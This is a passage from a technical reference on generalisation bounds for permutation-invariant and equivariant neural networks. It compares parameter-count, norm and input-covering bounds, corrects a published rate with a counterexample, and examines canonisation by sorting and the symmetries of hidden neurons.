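For deep networks, it is much harder to describe which weight settings give an invariant function. *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) says that Abu-Mostafa met the same difficulty with the VC dimension in 1993. Abu-Mostafa did not estimate how much smaller the VC dimension of the invariant part is.

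### Networks with equal norms

A ReLU neuron with weights $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives the same output when its two inputs are swapped, but one with weights $(1,0)$ does not. The spectral, Frobenius and (2,1) norms cannot distinguish these neurons, because for a single-neuron layer all three equal the length of the weight vector, which is 1 in both cases. The sum of the absolute weights is $\sqrt2$ for the first neuron and 1 for the second, but it is also $\sqrt2$ for a neuron with weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which is not invariant.

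So norms cannot identify an invariant network. Whether a norm bound is loose for a whole class of invariant networks is a separate matter, and linear functions again give a clear answer. With weight vectors of length at most $B$ and inputs of root-mean-square length $R$, their Rademacher complexity is at most $BR/\sqrt m$. An order-invariant linear function has equal weights, so it depends on the input only through the sum of the coordinates. Its weight vector is a multiple of $(1,\dots,1)/\sqrt n$, and $R$ in the bound becomes the root-mean-square value of

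$$\frac{x_1+\dots+x_n}{\sqrt n}.$$

If the coordinates are uncorrelated over the sample, with mean zero and equal variance, this value is $R/\sqrt n$. For $n=100$, the bound falls by a factor of 10 and the number of examples required falls by a factor of 100. If the coordinates of each input are all equal, the value is $R$ and invariance does not improve the bound. The norm bound can therefore be loose by a factor of $\sqrt n$, depending on the data.

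Some norm-based bounds do depend on the group. *Generalization Bounds for Equivariant Networks on Markov Data* (2025) gives a bound for equivariant layers that has the same form as that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. The factor that multiplies each layer's norm and the number inside the logarithm both depend on how the group acts on that layer. The first premise of Sannai and colleagues is therefore true of the bounds they cite, but not of every norm-based bound.

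### Any sharing with as many free weights

When an architecture enforces invariance by sharing weights, the parameter-count bound falls. For example, suppose a linear layer has 100 inputs between 0 and 1, 100 outputs, and matrix entries between −1 and 1. To approximate every output to within 0.01, a grid over the weights needs 15 bits per free weight. An unrestricted matrix has 10,000 free weights, which gives a bound of 150,000 bits. The Deep Sets pattern has only two, one for the diagonal entries and one for the rest, which reduces the bound to 30 bits.

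Weight sharing reduces the number of bits whether or not the resulting layer is symmetric. In the Deep Sets matrix, row $i$ has $a$ in position $i$ and $c$ everywhere else. Suppose instead that every row has $a$ in the first position and $c$ everywhere else. Every output is then $ax_1+c(x_2+\dots+x_n)$, so swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ changes each output and the sum of the outputs. This layer still has two free weights and needs 30 bits, as the Deep Sets layer does. The Frobenius and (2,1) norms are also the same, because each row contains the same numbers in a different order.

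John Shawe-Taylor had proved a general result of this kind decades earlier in *Building symmetries into feedforward networks* (1989), which extended a theorem of Minsky and Papert about perceptrons, networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Under that theorem, a perceptron that recognises a pattern invariant under a group of permutations can use equal weights for all features that the group maps to one another. Shawe-Taylor tied the weights of multilayer networks in a similar way and trained one to recognise graphs regardless of how their nodes were numbered.

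Shawe-Taylor's follow-up, *Threshold Network Learning in the Presence of Equivalences*, concerns the number of training examples. The units in these networks output 0 or 1. A network with $N$ units and a total of $W$ free weights and thresholds has VC dimension at most $2W\log_2(eN)$.

The proof counts output patterns on $m$ inputs, much like the proof for group-convolutional networks in the last section. A group of $c$ units with the same weights behaves like one unit evaluated on $mc$ inputs. Weight sharing therefore leaves fewer independent units, and evaluating each one on more inputs adds only a logarithmic factor to the bound.

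If the network classifies all $m$ examples correctly, its error rate is below $r$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

$$m\ge\frac{1}{r(1-\sqrt r)}\left[\log\frac{1.3}{\delta}+2W\log\frac{6\sqrt N}{r}\right].$$

A network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output unit has 10,201 weights and thresholds if none are shared. With $r=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formula requires about 1.9 million examples. The Deep Sets pattern reduces this to about 1,000 examples because it leaves only five free parameters: two weights and a threshold for the hidden units, and one weight and a threshold for the output.

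The theorem applies to what Shawe-Taylor calls equivalence networks, in which the sharing pattern only has to be consistent from layer to layer. It does not assume any symmetry, and Shawe-Taylor points out that equivalence networks are a far larger class than networks with a symmetry. A network whose pattern has the special value in the first column is an equivalence network and also needs about 1,000 examples. Sannai and colleagues cite a later paper on the same subject, *Sample sizes for threshold networks with equivalences* (1995), for the result that the sample size grows with the number of equivalence classes.

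Similarly, Behboodi and Cesa (2024) find in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* that some forms of weight sharing without equivariance have nearly the same norm-based guarantee as equivariant layers, though others do not.

### Where the parameter count is tight

A bound that also applies to other networks can still be tight for the order-invariant ones, provided that the invariant class has no much smaller cover. The matching lower bound of Ou and Bölcskei does not settle whether it has one, because the functions in their proof depend on a single input and so are not order-invariant.

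*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* proves upper and lower bounds for fixed architectures with shared weights. It treats convolutional networks that average over all positions at the end. If every filter covers only one position, such a network processes each point separately with the same weights, and the final average makes the output independent of the points' order. This is a Deep Sets network with linear ρ.

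With points in three dimensions and one hidden layer of 100 channels, this network has 300 weights and 100 biases in the hidden layer, and 101 parameters after it. As ε shrinks, its entropy is

$$401\log\frac1\varepsilon$$

plus an amount that stays bounded. The exponent is 401 instead of 501 because one can rescale each hidden channel without changing the function. This is a symmetry of the weights and has nothing to do with the order of the points. The number of points can affect the bounded amount but not the 401. A network for 1,000 points therefore has the same leading term as a network for two, although $1000!$ has 2,568 digits.

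For this class the conclusion of Sannai and colleagues fails. Once the bound allows for rescaling, no argument from input symmetry can reduce its leading term, because the network can compute that many distinguishable functions. Similarly, the VC result for group-convolutional networks in the last section shows that, at an equal parameter count, invariance lowers the worst-case VC dimension by at most a constant factor. The theorem here concerns fine accuracy, however. At a coarse ε the bounded amount can matter more, and the theorem leaves its size largely undetermined.

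A small parameter count may also exclude many invariant functions. *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* (2026) considers how many numbers φ must output for Deep Sets to approximate every continuous order-invariant function of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. φ needs at least $d(n-1)$ outputs, and $2nd+1$ are enough. For 1,000 points in three dimensions, the minimum is between 2,997 and 6,001. The network must therefore grow with $n$, even though the number of free weights in an equivariant layer does not.

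*Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning* (2026) uses $2dn+1$ outputs and finds that enforcing order invariance in this way does not reduce expressive power. Sannai and colleagues also prove that the number of parameters needed for a given accuracy grows, up to logarithmic factors, at the best rate for functions without symmetry. Invariant functions are a smaller set, but approximating all of them can still require a large network.

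### Three different claims

The phrase "little to do with invariance" can mean that the formula contains no term for symmetry, that the bound is loose, or that symmetry does not help. These claims need to be evaluated separately.

The usual formulas contain no term for the group, but in an architecture with shared weights, the parameter count already includes the reduction due to symmetry.

The parameter-count bound is loose for invariant linear functions, and the norm bound can be too. But for the order-invariant network with 501 parameters, the parameter-count bound is nearly exact at fine ε, and its leading term is exact after correcting for rescaling. This describes how closely the bound matches the covering number, not the generalisation gap of a trained network.

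Sannai and colleagues do not make the third claim, and an argument that uses no covering numbers shows that it is false. Suppose the correct answer is order-invariant and every order of an input is equally likely. Averaging any predictor over all the orders gives an invariant predictor whose expected squared error is no larger than the original's, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

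Zaheer and colleagues also compared Deep Sets with two recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time, on adding up digits. All the models had similar numbers of layers and parameters. They were trained on sets of at most 10 digits, and Deep Sets was far more accurate on longer sets, of up to 100 digits. This is evidence that architecture matters when parameter counts are similar. The comparison does not measure the generalisation gap, because the test sets were longer than any in training.

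### Covering the inputs

Sokolić and colleagues derived a bound that accounts for symmetry by covering the set of inputs instead of the set of functions, which leaves the weights out of the bound. They assume that the network never increases the distance between two inputs, that it classifies every training example correctly with a score of at least $\gamma$, and that the set of possible inputs consists of $T$ transformed copies of a smaller base set. The score is $\sqrt2$ times the difference between the network's output for the correct class and its highest output for any other class.

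Let $K$ be the number of balls of radius $\gamma/2$ needed to cover the base set. Two inputs in the same ball are at most γ apart, so their outputs are too. If one of them is a training example, the other cannot cross into another class. For an invariant network, this extends to all the transformed copies of the ball. The classifier therefore gives a single label to each of the regions that contain training examples, and with $C$ classes the gap is at most

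$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log 2\cdot CK}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Without invariance, $K$ has to be the covering number of the full set of inputs. If that number is $T$ times larger than the $K$ used with invariance, then invariance reduces the first term by a factor of $\sqrt T$ and the number of examples needed to keep that term at a given size by a factor of $T$.

$K$ appears in the bound without a logarithm, which makes the saving this large but also makes the bound itself large. If the base set is a cube with ten coordinates between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.2, $K$ is at least $5^{10}$, or 9.8 million. With two classes, the bound's first term falls below 1 only after 27 million examples.

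The full factor of $\sqrt T$ requires more assumptions. The transformations must not shrink distances, and different transformations must take any inputs in the base set to points more than γ apart. Sokolić and colleagues check this for four simple shapes in images of 16 by 16 pixels. An image can be shifted in 256 ways if pixels that leave one side return on the other. The shifted copies are far enough apart for γ below 0.75, and the bound falls by a factor of 16. Quarter turns of a cross or a circle do not lower the bound, because the copies coincide.

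Reordering the coordinates of a cube also breaks the separation condition, since swapping the coordinates of (0.50, 0.51) gives (0.51, 0.50), which is almost the same point. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the condition by covering the quotient space directly, and proves that for a finite group $G$ this reduces the covering number by a factor of at most $|G|$. For the unit square under the swap, where $|G| = 2$, the covering number at ε = 0.1 falls only from 25 to 15 when distance is the larger coordinate difference, because the swap maps each of the five diagonal cells to itself.

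Sokolić and colleagues tested their prediction on MNIST digits rotated by random multiples of 180, 90 or 45 degrees, so that $T$ was 2, 4 or 8. They trained an ordinary convolutional network and a rotation-invariant version on between 1,000 and 50,000 images. The invariant network's gap was about the same for all three values of $T$, while the ordinary network's gap grew with $T$. The ratio of the two gaps roughly followed $\sqrt T$. It was higher than predicted for small training sets and lower for large ones, perhaps because the ordinary network learned some of the invariance from the additional data.

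Sannai and colleagues object that the base set is often hard to find, for example when the inputs are graphs and the group renumbers their nodes. They also object to the stability assumption, which they say deep learning does not satisfy. This second objection is weaker, because their own proof also assumes a fixed Lipschitz constant. Dividing a network's outputs by this constant makes the network meet the limit of Sokolić and colleagues, but it also makes γ smaller. However, the bound of Sannai and colleagues needs neither the margin nor the base set.

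## Covering the inputs instead of the weights: bounds for sets and point clouds

Like Sokolić and colleagues, Sannai and colleagues start from a cover of the inputs. They turn it into a cover of the functions, so the usual argument that bounds the generalisation gap using covering numbers still applies.

### Invariant functions as functions of orbits

An invariant function has the same value at every point of an orbit, so invariant functions correspond one-to-one with functions on the quotient space. Sannai and colleagues state in their Proposition 4 that this correspondence preserves the Lipschitz constant, if the distance between two orbits is the smallest distance between a point of one and a point of the other. For example, (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3) differ by 0.4 in each coordinate. Swapping the coordinates of the second point gives (0.3, 0.6), so the two orbits are only 0.1 apart when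 distance is measured by the larger coordinate difference. The values of an invariant function with Lipschitz constant 1 at the two original points can therefore differ by at most 0.1.

Their Proposition 5 uses this correspondence to transfer covers. The distance between two invariant functions is the same on the quotient space as on the original inputs, so a cover of the functions on the quotient space gives a cover of the same size for the invariant functions.

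Proposition 6 then bounds the covering number of the functions by that of the quotient space, which we write as $K(\varepsilon)$. The proof applies the cell argument for Lipschitz functions to balls in the quotient space. In a simplified version, the functions have Lipschitz constant 1 and values between 0 and 1, and we record each function's value at the centres of $K(\varepsilon)$ covering balls of radius ε, rounded down to a multiple of ε. Two functions with the same record differ by less than ε at the centres and by less than 3ε everywhere. Each centre has at most $1/\varepsilon+1$ possible rounded values, and therefore

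$$\log N(3\varepsilon)\le K(\varepsilon)\,\log\left(\frac1\varepsilon+1\right).$$

The number of balls multiplies the logarithm. If a symmetry divides $K$ by $|G|$, it also divides this bound on the entropy by $|G|$.

Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, quote a sharper estimate by Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov. For the class of all such functions, it gives

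$$K(2\varepsilon)\le\log_2N(\varepsilon)\le K(\varepsilon/2)+\log_2\left(\frac1\varepsilon+1\right).$$

The upper bound uses only about one bit per ball, and the lower bound shows that the class needs about that many. The estimate requires every set of diameter $2r$ to fit in a ball of radius $r$, and sorted lists of numbers satisfy this condition in the largest-coordinate distance.

The number of weights does not appear in any of these inequalities, so they hold for networks of any size whose Lipschitz constants stay below a fixed limit.

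### The theorems of Sannai and colleagues

When the group contains all reorderings of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, every orbit contains exactly one list in decreasing order. The quotient space is therefore the region where $x_1\ge x_2\ge\dots\ge x_n$. The unit cube $[0,1]^n$ consists of $n!$ such regions, one for each order, so each has volume $1/n!$.

A smaller group of reorderings needs $n!/|G|$ of these regions to represent every orbit. With three inputs and the group of cyclic shifts, $|G|=3$ and two of the six regions are enough. Sannai and colleagues conclude that for small enough ε,

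$$K(\varepsilon)\le\frac{C}{|G|\,\varepsilon^n}.$$

This also covers graphs. If a $v \times v$ table records which nodes are connected, renumbering the nodes reorders its $v^2$ entries, and the group of renumberings has order $v!$.

Their main theorem says that for invariant networks with outputs of size at most 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_f|R(f)-R_m(f)|\le\sqrt{\frac{C}{|G|\,m^{2/n}}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

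where $C$ does not depend on $n$, $m$ or δ. For order-invariant networks, the first term contains a factor of $1/\sqrt{n!}$. It falls more slowly with $m$ as $n$ increases, but they argue that the factorial more than makes up for this.

A second theorem covers equivariant networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, assuming that the group can move any coordinate to any other. One output function then determines the others. With three inputs and all reorderings, the second output at $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ equals the first output at $(x_2,x_1,x_3)$. The first output is invariant under the transformations that fix the first coordinate, such as swapping $x_2$ and $x_3$ in this example. These transformations form a smaller group, the stabiliser, whose order replaces $|G|$ in the theorem. This order is $(n-1)!$ for all reorderings but only 1 for cyclic shifts, so the theorem gives no reduction for cyclic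 shifts.

The saving from the group is larger than in the theorem, however, if we compare equivariant networks with ordinary networks that have $n$ outputs. Covering $n$ unrelated outputs takes $n$ times the entropy of covering one. Equivariance removes this factor as well as the order of the stabiliser, and the product of the two is $|G|$.

### Checking the rate

The calculations under this heading are this reference's own. Suppose that the entropy is at most $A/(|G|\varepsilon^n)$ for a constant $A$, leaving out the logarithm, and that $n>2$. Dudley's integral with lower limit α gives

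$$4\alpha+\frac{24}{n-2}\sqrt{\frac{A}{m|G|}}\;\alpha^{1-n/2}.$$

The minimum is at $\alpha=(9A/(m|G|))^{1/n}$, where the bound equals

$$\frac{4n}{n-2}\left(\frac{9A}{m|G|}\right)^{1/n}.$$

The gap is therefore of order $(m|G|)^{-1/n}$. The theorem instead has $|G|^{-1/2}m^{-1/n}$, which is far smaller when the group is large.

In their appendix, Sannai and colleagues say only to substitute the entropy bound into the integral, and they do not evaluate it. If we choose $\alpha=m^{-1/n}$, the second term of the expression above becomes a constant times $|G|^{-1/2}m^{-1/n}$, which is the printed rate. But the term $4\alpha$ is then $4m^{-1/n}$, which is larger and does not depend on the group. So this choice gives the printed rate only if we drop $4\alpha$.

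The printed rate has a counterexample, so a better proof could not establish it. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed over the cube, the correct answer is always 0, and the loss is the size of the prediction. Let $f(x)$ be the largest-coordinate distance from $x$ to the nearest transformed copy of any training input. This function is invariant, with Lipschitz constant 1 and training loss 0. A large enough ReLU network can compute it exactly, since it uses only maxima, minima and differences.

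There are at most $m|G|$ transformed copies, so the points within distance $r$ of one of them fill a volume of at most $m|G|(2r)^n$. For $r=\tfrac12(2m|G|)^{-1/n}$ this is one half. At least half of all inputs are then farther than $r$ from every copy, and the expected loss is at least

$$\frac14\,(2m|G|)^{-1/n}.$$

The corrected rate therefore depends on $m$ and $|G|$ in the right way. For large $m$, this lower bound exceeds the printed main term by a factor proportional to $|G|^{1/2-1/n}$. When $|G|=n!$, that factor grows without limit as $n$ increases, so no constant $C$ independent of $n$ can make the theorem true for networks of unrestricted size.

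The theorem also omits an assumption its proof needs. Proposition 6 requires a limit on the Lipschitz constant, but the theorem requires only bounded outputs. Without that limit, a sufficiently large network can output 0 at every training input and its copies and rise to 1 almost immediately around them, so its gap is close to 1 for any number of examples.

Petrache and Trivedi had already published a bound with the corrected form. They put a similar entropy bound into Dudley's integral and get a rate of order $(m|G|)^{-1/d_0}$, where $d_0$ is the dimension of a set with one representative per orbit. Their theorem requires the transformed copies of this set to stay well apart, and they say their method does not handle the group of all permutations.

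They also state a faster rate, of order $(m|G|)^{-1/2}$, for finite groups and large samples. The nearest-copy function shows that this rate cannot hold when the inputs fill a region of more than two dimensions. Their derivation treats the input covering number as constant once ε is smaller than the spacing between group elements, but covering a continuous region takes more and more balls as ε shrinks, whether or not the group is finite.

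### Cell counts at a fixed resolution

The factor $1/n!$ in the covering lemma holds only for very small ε. With $C=1$, the formula $1/(n!\,\varepsilon^n)$ falls below 1 when ε is larger than roughly $e/n$, but every cover needs at least one ball. For $n=100$, this threshold is about 0.026.

Sannai and colleagues run into this problem when they apply their bound to the Deep Sets experiment, with 9,843 training examples and $n=100$. They put the main term at about $10^{-156}$, but their printed formula gives $10^{-79}$. Their figure is close to what the formula would give without the square root. The second term is about 0.02 at 90% confidence, so the whole bound is at least that large with either value.

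The corrected expression $(m|G|)^{-1/n}$ is 0.024 without its constants, compared with 0.91 for a trivial group. This is a 38-fold improvement, but it also relies on the lemma at values of ε where the lemma fails. With $\alpha=m^{-1/n}=0.91$, the lemma would give a cover with $10^{-154}$ balls.

An exact count of cells avoids the difficulty. Sverdlov and colleagues consider $n$ points in a $d$-dimensional unit cube. They divide the cube into $k^d$ small cubes, with $k=\lceil1/(2\varepsilon)\rceil$, and move every point to the centre of its small cube. If the order of the points does not matter, only the number of points in each small cube matters. Distributing $n$ identical points among $k^d$ small cubes is a standard counting problem, and the result is

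$$K(\varepsilon)\le\binom{n+k^d-1}{n}.$$

For $k=5$ and ε = 0.1, no smaller cover exists. To see this for lists of numbers, consider all sorted lists with entries from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Any two of them differ by at least 0.25 somewhere, so no ball of radius 0.1 can contain both, and there are exactly as many of these lists as the formula gives. The counts for $d=1$ are:

| Numbers in the list | Cells without symmetry | Cells with order invariance | Reduction | $n!$ |
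|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 15 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 | 9,756 | 3,628,800 |
| 100 | $8\times10^{69}$ | 4.6 million | $1.7\times10^{63}$ | $9\times10^{157}$ |

The reduction is enormous but far below $n!$. A cell has $n!$ different reorderings only if all its entries are different, which is impossible for a list of 100 numbers when only five values are available.

The count gets close to $k^n/n!$ only when $k$ is at least about $n^2$. With $n=10$ and $k=100$, it is 55% higher than $k^n/n!$. For $n=100$, this condition requires an ε of about 0.00005. Dudley's integral reaches that scale only with more than $10^{240}$ examples, so no realistic sample is large enough for the full factor of $100!$ to apply.

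With 9,843 examples, the exact count does not give a useful guarantee, because the one-cover bound for predictions between 0 and 1 is above 1 for every ε. At ε = 1/3, for example, the cover has 5,151 cells, the approximation term is 0.67 and the square-root term is 0.43.

Real point clouds need more cells because their points have three coordinates. At $k=5$ there are 125 small cubes, and ignoring the order of the points reduces the number of cells for 100 points from $5\times10^{209}$ to $4\times10^{65}$. Both numbers exceed the size of any data set. For fixed $k$ and $d$, the count grows only polynomially with the number of points, as Sverdlov and colleagues emphasise, but here the polynomial has degree 124.

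### When covering the weights takes fewer bits

As ε shrinks, a cover of the inputs grows much faster than a cover of the weights, which grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. We can use the five-layer network with 10 inputs and 31,501 parameters to see where the two sizes cross. If the functions have Lipschitz constant 1 and values between 0 and 1, Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's estimate for the input covers is one bit for each cell of radius ε/2, plus a few extra bits.

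| Accuracy ε | Input cover, no symmetry (bits) | Input cover, order-invariant (bits) | Weight cover (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.05 million | 286 | 1.23 million |
| 0.2 | 9.77 million | 1,001 | 1.23 million |
| 0.1 | $10^{10}$ | 92,378 | 1.26 million |
| 0.05 | $10^{13}$ | 20 million | 1.29 million |
| 0.01 | $10^{20}$ | $4\times10^{13}$ | 1.39 million |

Without symmetry, the input cover is smaller than the weight cover only when ε is at least about 0.25. For order-invariant functions, it is smaller for ε down to about 0.07. In that range, the input cover greatly improves on the parameter-count bound for the invariant members of the class, as Sannai and colleagues intended. At ε = 0.01, it does not improve on that bound.

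For 100 inputs, the input cover has 4.6 million cells. A fully connected network with the same hidden layers now has 40,501 parameters and needs 1.58 million bits at ε = 0.2, about a third as many as the input cover. At ε = 0.25, the input cover needs only 176,851 bits, again fewer than the network.

Weight sharing moves the crossover much further. A Deep Sets network for 100 numbers, with one hidden layer of 100 channels, an average over the numbers and a linear output, has 301 parameters. Covering its weights takes about 3,600 bits at ε = 0.2, over a thousand times fewer than the input cover.

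If the Lipschitz constant is Λ instead of 1, the input cover needs cells Λ times smaller. The weight limits alone allow the five-layer network with 10 inputs to have a Lipschitz constant as large as $10^9$, so the table applies only to networks in the class whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

The weight cover can be much smaller only because a network of fixed size can't approximate every invariant Lipschitz function. *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning* finds that both Deep Sets and ordinary ReLU networks need about $(1/\varepsilon)^{n/2}$ parameters to approximate all such functions of $n$ numbers to accuracy $\varepsilon$. A finite group does not change this exponent because it does not reduce the dimension of the inputs.

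### Sorting the input before an ordinary network

An ordinary network becomes invariant if we first replace each input by a fixed representative of its orbit, a step called canonisation. Sorting a list of numbers is an example. Averaging a network's output over all $n!$ orders also produces an invariant function, but sorting takes much less computation.

Sverdlov and colleagues compare these approaches with a bound that covers the inputs and applies to the single function chosen by training. If that function, the target function and the loss all have Lipschitz constant 1, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most

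$$4\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2K\log2+2\log(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For an invariant or averaged network, $K$ is the covering number of the quotient space. For a canonised network, it is the covering number of the set of chosen representatives, and for an ordinary network, it is the covering number of the whole input space. The representatives are a subset of the inputs, and a cover of them also covers the quotient space. The bound is therefore smallest for invariant networks, larger for canonised networks, and largest for ordinary networks.

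Sverdlov and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking compares only upper bounds and that the Lipschitz constants may differ between approaches.

Where canonisation falls between the two extremes depends on its continuity. Sorting numbers never increases the largest-coordinate distance between two lists, and the sorted lists have the same covering number as the quotient space, so canonising by sorting does not loosen the bound.

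Points with two or more coordinates have no continuous canonisation under reordering. The obvious method, lexicographic sorting, orders the points by their first coordinate and uses the next coordinate to break ties. If the points are (0.500, 0.1) and (0.501, 0.9), moving the first to (0.502, 0.1) swaps their order, and the list of second coordinates jumps from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1).

When all the first coordinates are almost equal, tiny changes in them can put the points in any order, so a cover of the sorted lists must allow for every arrangement of the remaining coordinates. Sverdlov and colleagues prove that such a cover needs at least $(1/(2\varepsilon))^{(d-1)n+1}$ balls when $1/(2\varepsilon)$ is a whole number of at least 2. This bound grows exponentially with the number of points $n$.

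Sorting along a Hilbert curve avoids the worst of these jumps. The curve passes through the whole square or cube, and the method orders points by their position along it. Positions close together on the curve are also close in space, so points that trade places in the order tend to have similar coordinates. Point Transformer V3, a network for point clouds, uses this ordering. Sverdlov and colleagues prove that the covering number of the representatives this ordering produces grows only polynomially with $n$.

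For points in the plane and ε = 0.1, the upper bound for Hilbert sorting with a very fine curve falls below the lower bound for lexicographic sorting only from about 580 points on. For 100 points, the quotient space needs at most $3\times10^{25}$ balls and lexicographic sorting at least $4\times10^{70}$, while the upper bound for Hilbert sorting is about $10^{135}$, not far below the $6\times10^{139}$ for no sorting. The proof therefore doesn't show which sorting method is better for small point clouds.

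Measurements on real objects give more direct support. Sverdlov and colleagues used ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes in 40 classes, and computed the average distance from each test object to the nearest training object of the same class. They then trained a plain fully connected network, with and without sorting, and a Deep Sets network.

| Method | Average distance to nearest training object | Test accuracy | Training minus test accuracy |
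|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 0.382 | 44.1% | 55.9 points |
| Lexicographic sorting | 0.299 | 69.2% | 25.6 points |
| Hilbert sorting | 0.195 | 74.2% | 8.2 points |
| Deep Sets (orbit distance) | 0.096 | 75.5% | 3.9 points |

The order agrees with the theory in every column, but the gap alone exaggerates the difference between the sorting methods. Training accuracy was 94.8% with lexicographic sorting and 82.4% with Hilbert sorting, so part of Hilbert sorting's smaller gap comes from a worse fit to the training data. Deep Sets also differs in architecture from the other three networks, so its result is weaker evidence about the effect of invariance alone.

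When the group $G$ is small, the theory allows only a small difference, because the covering numbers differ by a factor of at most $|G|$. On MNIST digits, with the four quarter turns as the group, an ordinary convolutional network reached 94.7% accuracy, two canonised versions reached 95.5% and 96.5%, and a version averaged over the turns reached 97.3%.

### The group as a source of extra data

In the corrected bound, $m$ and $|G|$ appear only as a product, so each example counts as $|G|$ examples. Other theories of learning lead to the same idea without covering a class of networks.

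PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning studies how many examples a learner needs to reach a small error with high probability. Bryn Elesedy's *Group Symmetry in PAC Learning* (2022) gives bounds for invariant and equivariant models by reducing the inputs to orbit representatives. Petrache and Trivedi report an error in the proof of the paper's main theorem, which Elesedy's later dissertation seems to correct.

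Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, note that Elesedy's result is only an upper bound on the number of examples needed. They determine the optimal number up to logarithmic factors when some function in the class labels all the data and their transformed copies correctly. This number depends on a version of the VC dimension that counts orbits instead of inputs. The dimension is the largest number of orbits that the class can label in every possible way using functions that are constant on each orbit.

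For example, $k$ upright images and their rotations by $n$ equally spaced angles give $nk$ inputs in $k$ orbits. A class that can label these inputs in every way has VC dimension $nk$. Invariance forces all the images in an orbit to share a label, so the dimension falls to $k$, a reduction by a factor of $|G|=n$. This does not contradict the result for group-convolutional networks, where invariance hardly changed the VC dimension, because that result compared networks with the same number of parameters, whereas here invariance restricts a class that could label every rotated copy separately.

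Adding the transformed copies to the training set also helps, but Shao and colleagues show that it is not optimal. A function learned this way is constant on the orbits of the training examples, but it may still give different labels to transformed copies of a new input.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, find a precise gain for another method. Kernel ridge regression chooses a function by minimising the squared error on the training data plus a penalty for roughness. They assume that the target function is invariant and has $s$ square-integrable derivatives. If the quotient space has dimension $d$ and volume $V$, and the noise in the answers has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error beyond the noise is of order

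$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2V}{m}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)}.$$

They prove that no other estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A finite group divides the volume by $|G|$, which has the same effect as multiplying $m$ by $|G|$. For example, with $s=d$ and a group of order 8, the error falls by a factor of $8^{2/3}=4$.

The proof relies on writing functions as sums of waves of increasing frequency and counting the invariant waves. On a circle, only waves whose frequency is a multiple of $q$ are invariant under rotation by $1/q$ of a turn. At high frequencies, about one in $q$ waves is invariant, so the data have to determine only $1/q$ as many coefficients.

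Continuous groups can also reduce the dimension. Under rotations of a sphere about a fixed axis, orbits differ only in latitude, so $d$ drops from 2 to 1. For $s=2$, the error then decreases as $m^{-0.8}$ instead of $m^{-0.67}$.

The theorem requires $s>d/2$. For order-invariant functions of 100 numbers, this means more than 50 derivatives, a much stronger assumption than a limit on the Lipschitz constant.

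Even with enough smoothness, the gain from invariance approaches the full factor of $|G|$ only as the number of examples grows, as Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) found for finite groups acting on spheres in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*. Counting polynomial coefficients helps explain why. In ten variables, polynomials of degree at most 2 have 66 coefficients. The order-invariant ones have four, one each for the constant, the sum of the variables, the sum of their squares and the sum of their pairwise products. With only enough data to fit polynomials of this degree, order invariance reduces the number of coefficients by a factor of 16.5, although the group has 3,628,800 elements.

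## Networks with interchangeable hidden neurons

Reordering or rescaling a network's hidden ReLU neurons leaves its function unchanged, so a grid over the weights contains many duplicates. Removing them tightens the parameter-count bound, even for networks with no input symmetry.

### One function at 18 grid points

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden ReLU neurons and the output

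$$f(x)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac12x-\tfrac14\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac12x+\tfrac14\big).$$

Swapping the neurons only swaps the two terms. If we double the weight and bias inside the first ReLU and halve the factor in front of it, the first term becomes $\tfrac14\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$, which is the same function as before. Halving the weight and bias and doubling the factor also leaves the function unchanged.

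Suppose every parameter must be a multiple of 1/8 between −1 and 1. Each neuron then has exactly three settings that produce its term, and the neurons can come in two orders, so 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 grid points produce $f$.

The neurons have only two orders, however fine the grid is. But the rescaled settings form a continuous surface with one dimension for each neuron, and the number of grid points near it keeps growing as the spacing shrinks. Reordering can therefore only divide the covering number by a constant, while rescaling can lower the power of $1/\varepsilon$.

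### Sorting the neurons by their biases

In *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, Guohao Shen used reordering to improve the covering bound. We can list the $d$ neurons of a hidden layer in decreasing order of bias without changing the function the network computes. We therefore only have to cover the weight settings with sorted biases, which fill $1/d!$ of the parameter cube, just as sorted lists of inputs fill $1/n!$ of the input cube.

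The same works for each hidden layer of a deep network. With $L$ layers of weights and hidden widths $d_1,\dots,d_{L-1}$, the number of orderings is

$$P=d_1!\,d_2!\cdots d_{L-1}!,$$

and Shen's bound has the form $(C/\varepsilon)^S/P$. It allows biases and any activation function that is Lipschitz on bounded ranges.

The proof has a gap. It bounds the number of balls by the volume of the region divided by the volume of a small cube, but a line segment in the plane has zero area and still needs at least one ball. The covering lemma of Sannai and colleagues fails at coarse ε for a similar reason. A direct count of the orderings repairs this proof, with slightly different constants.

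### Moving the weights to the faces of the cube

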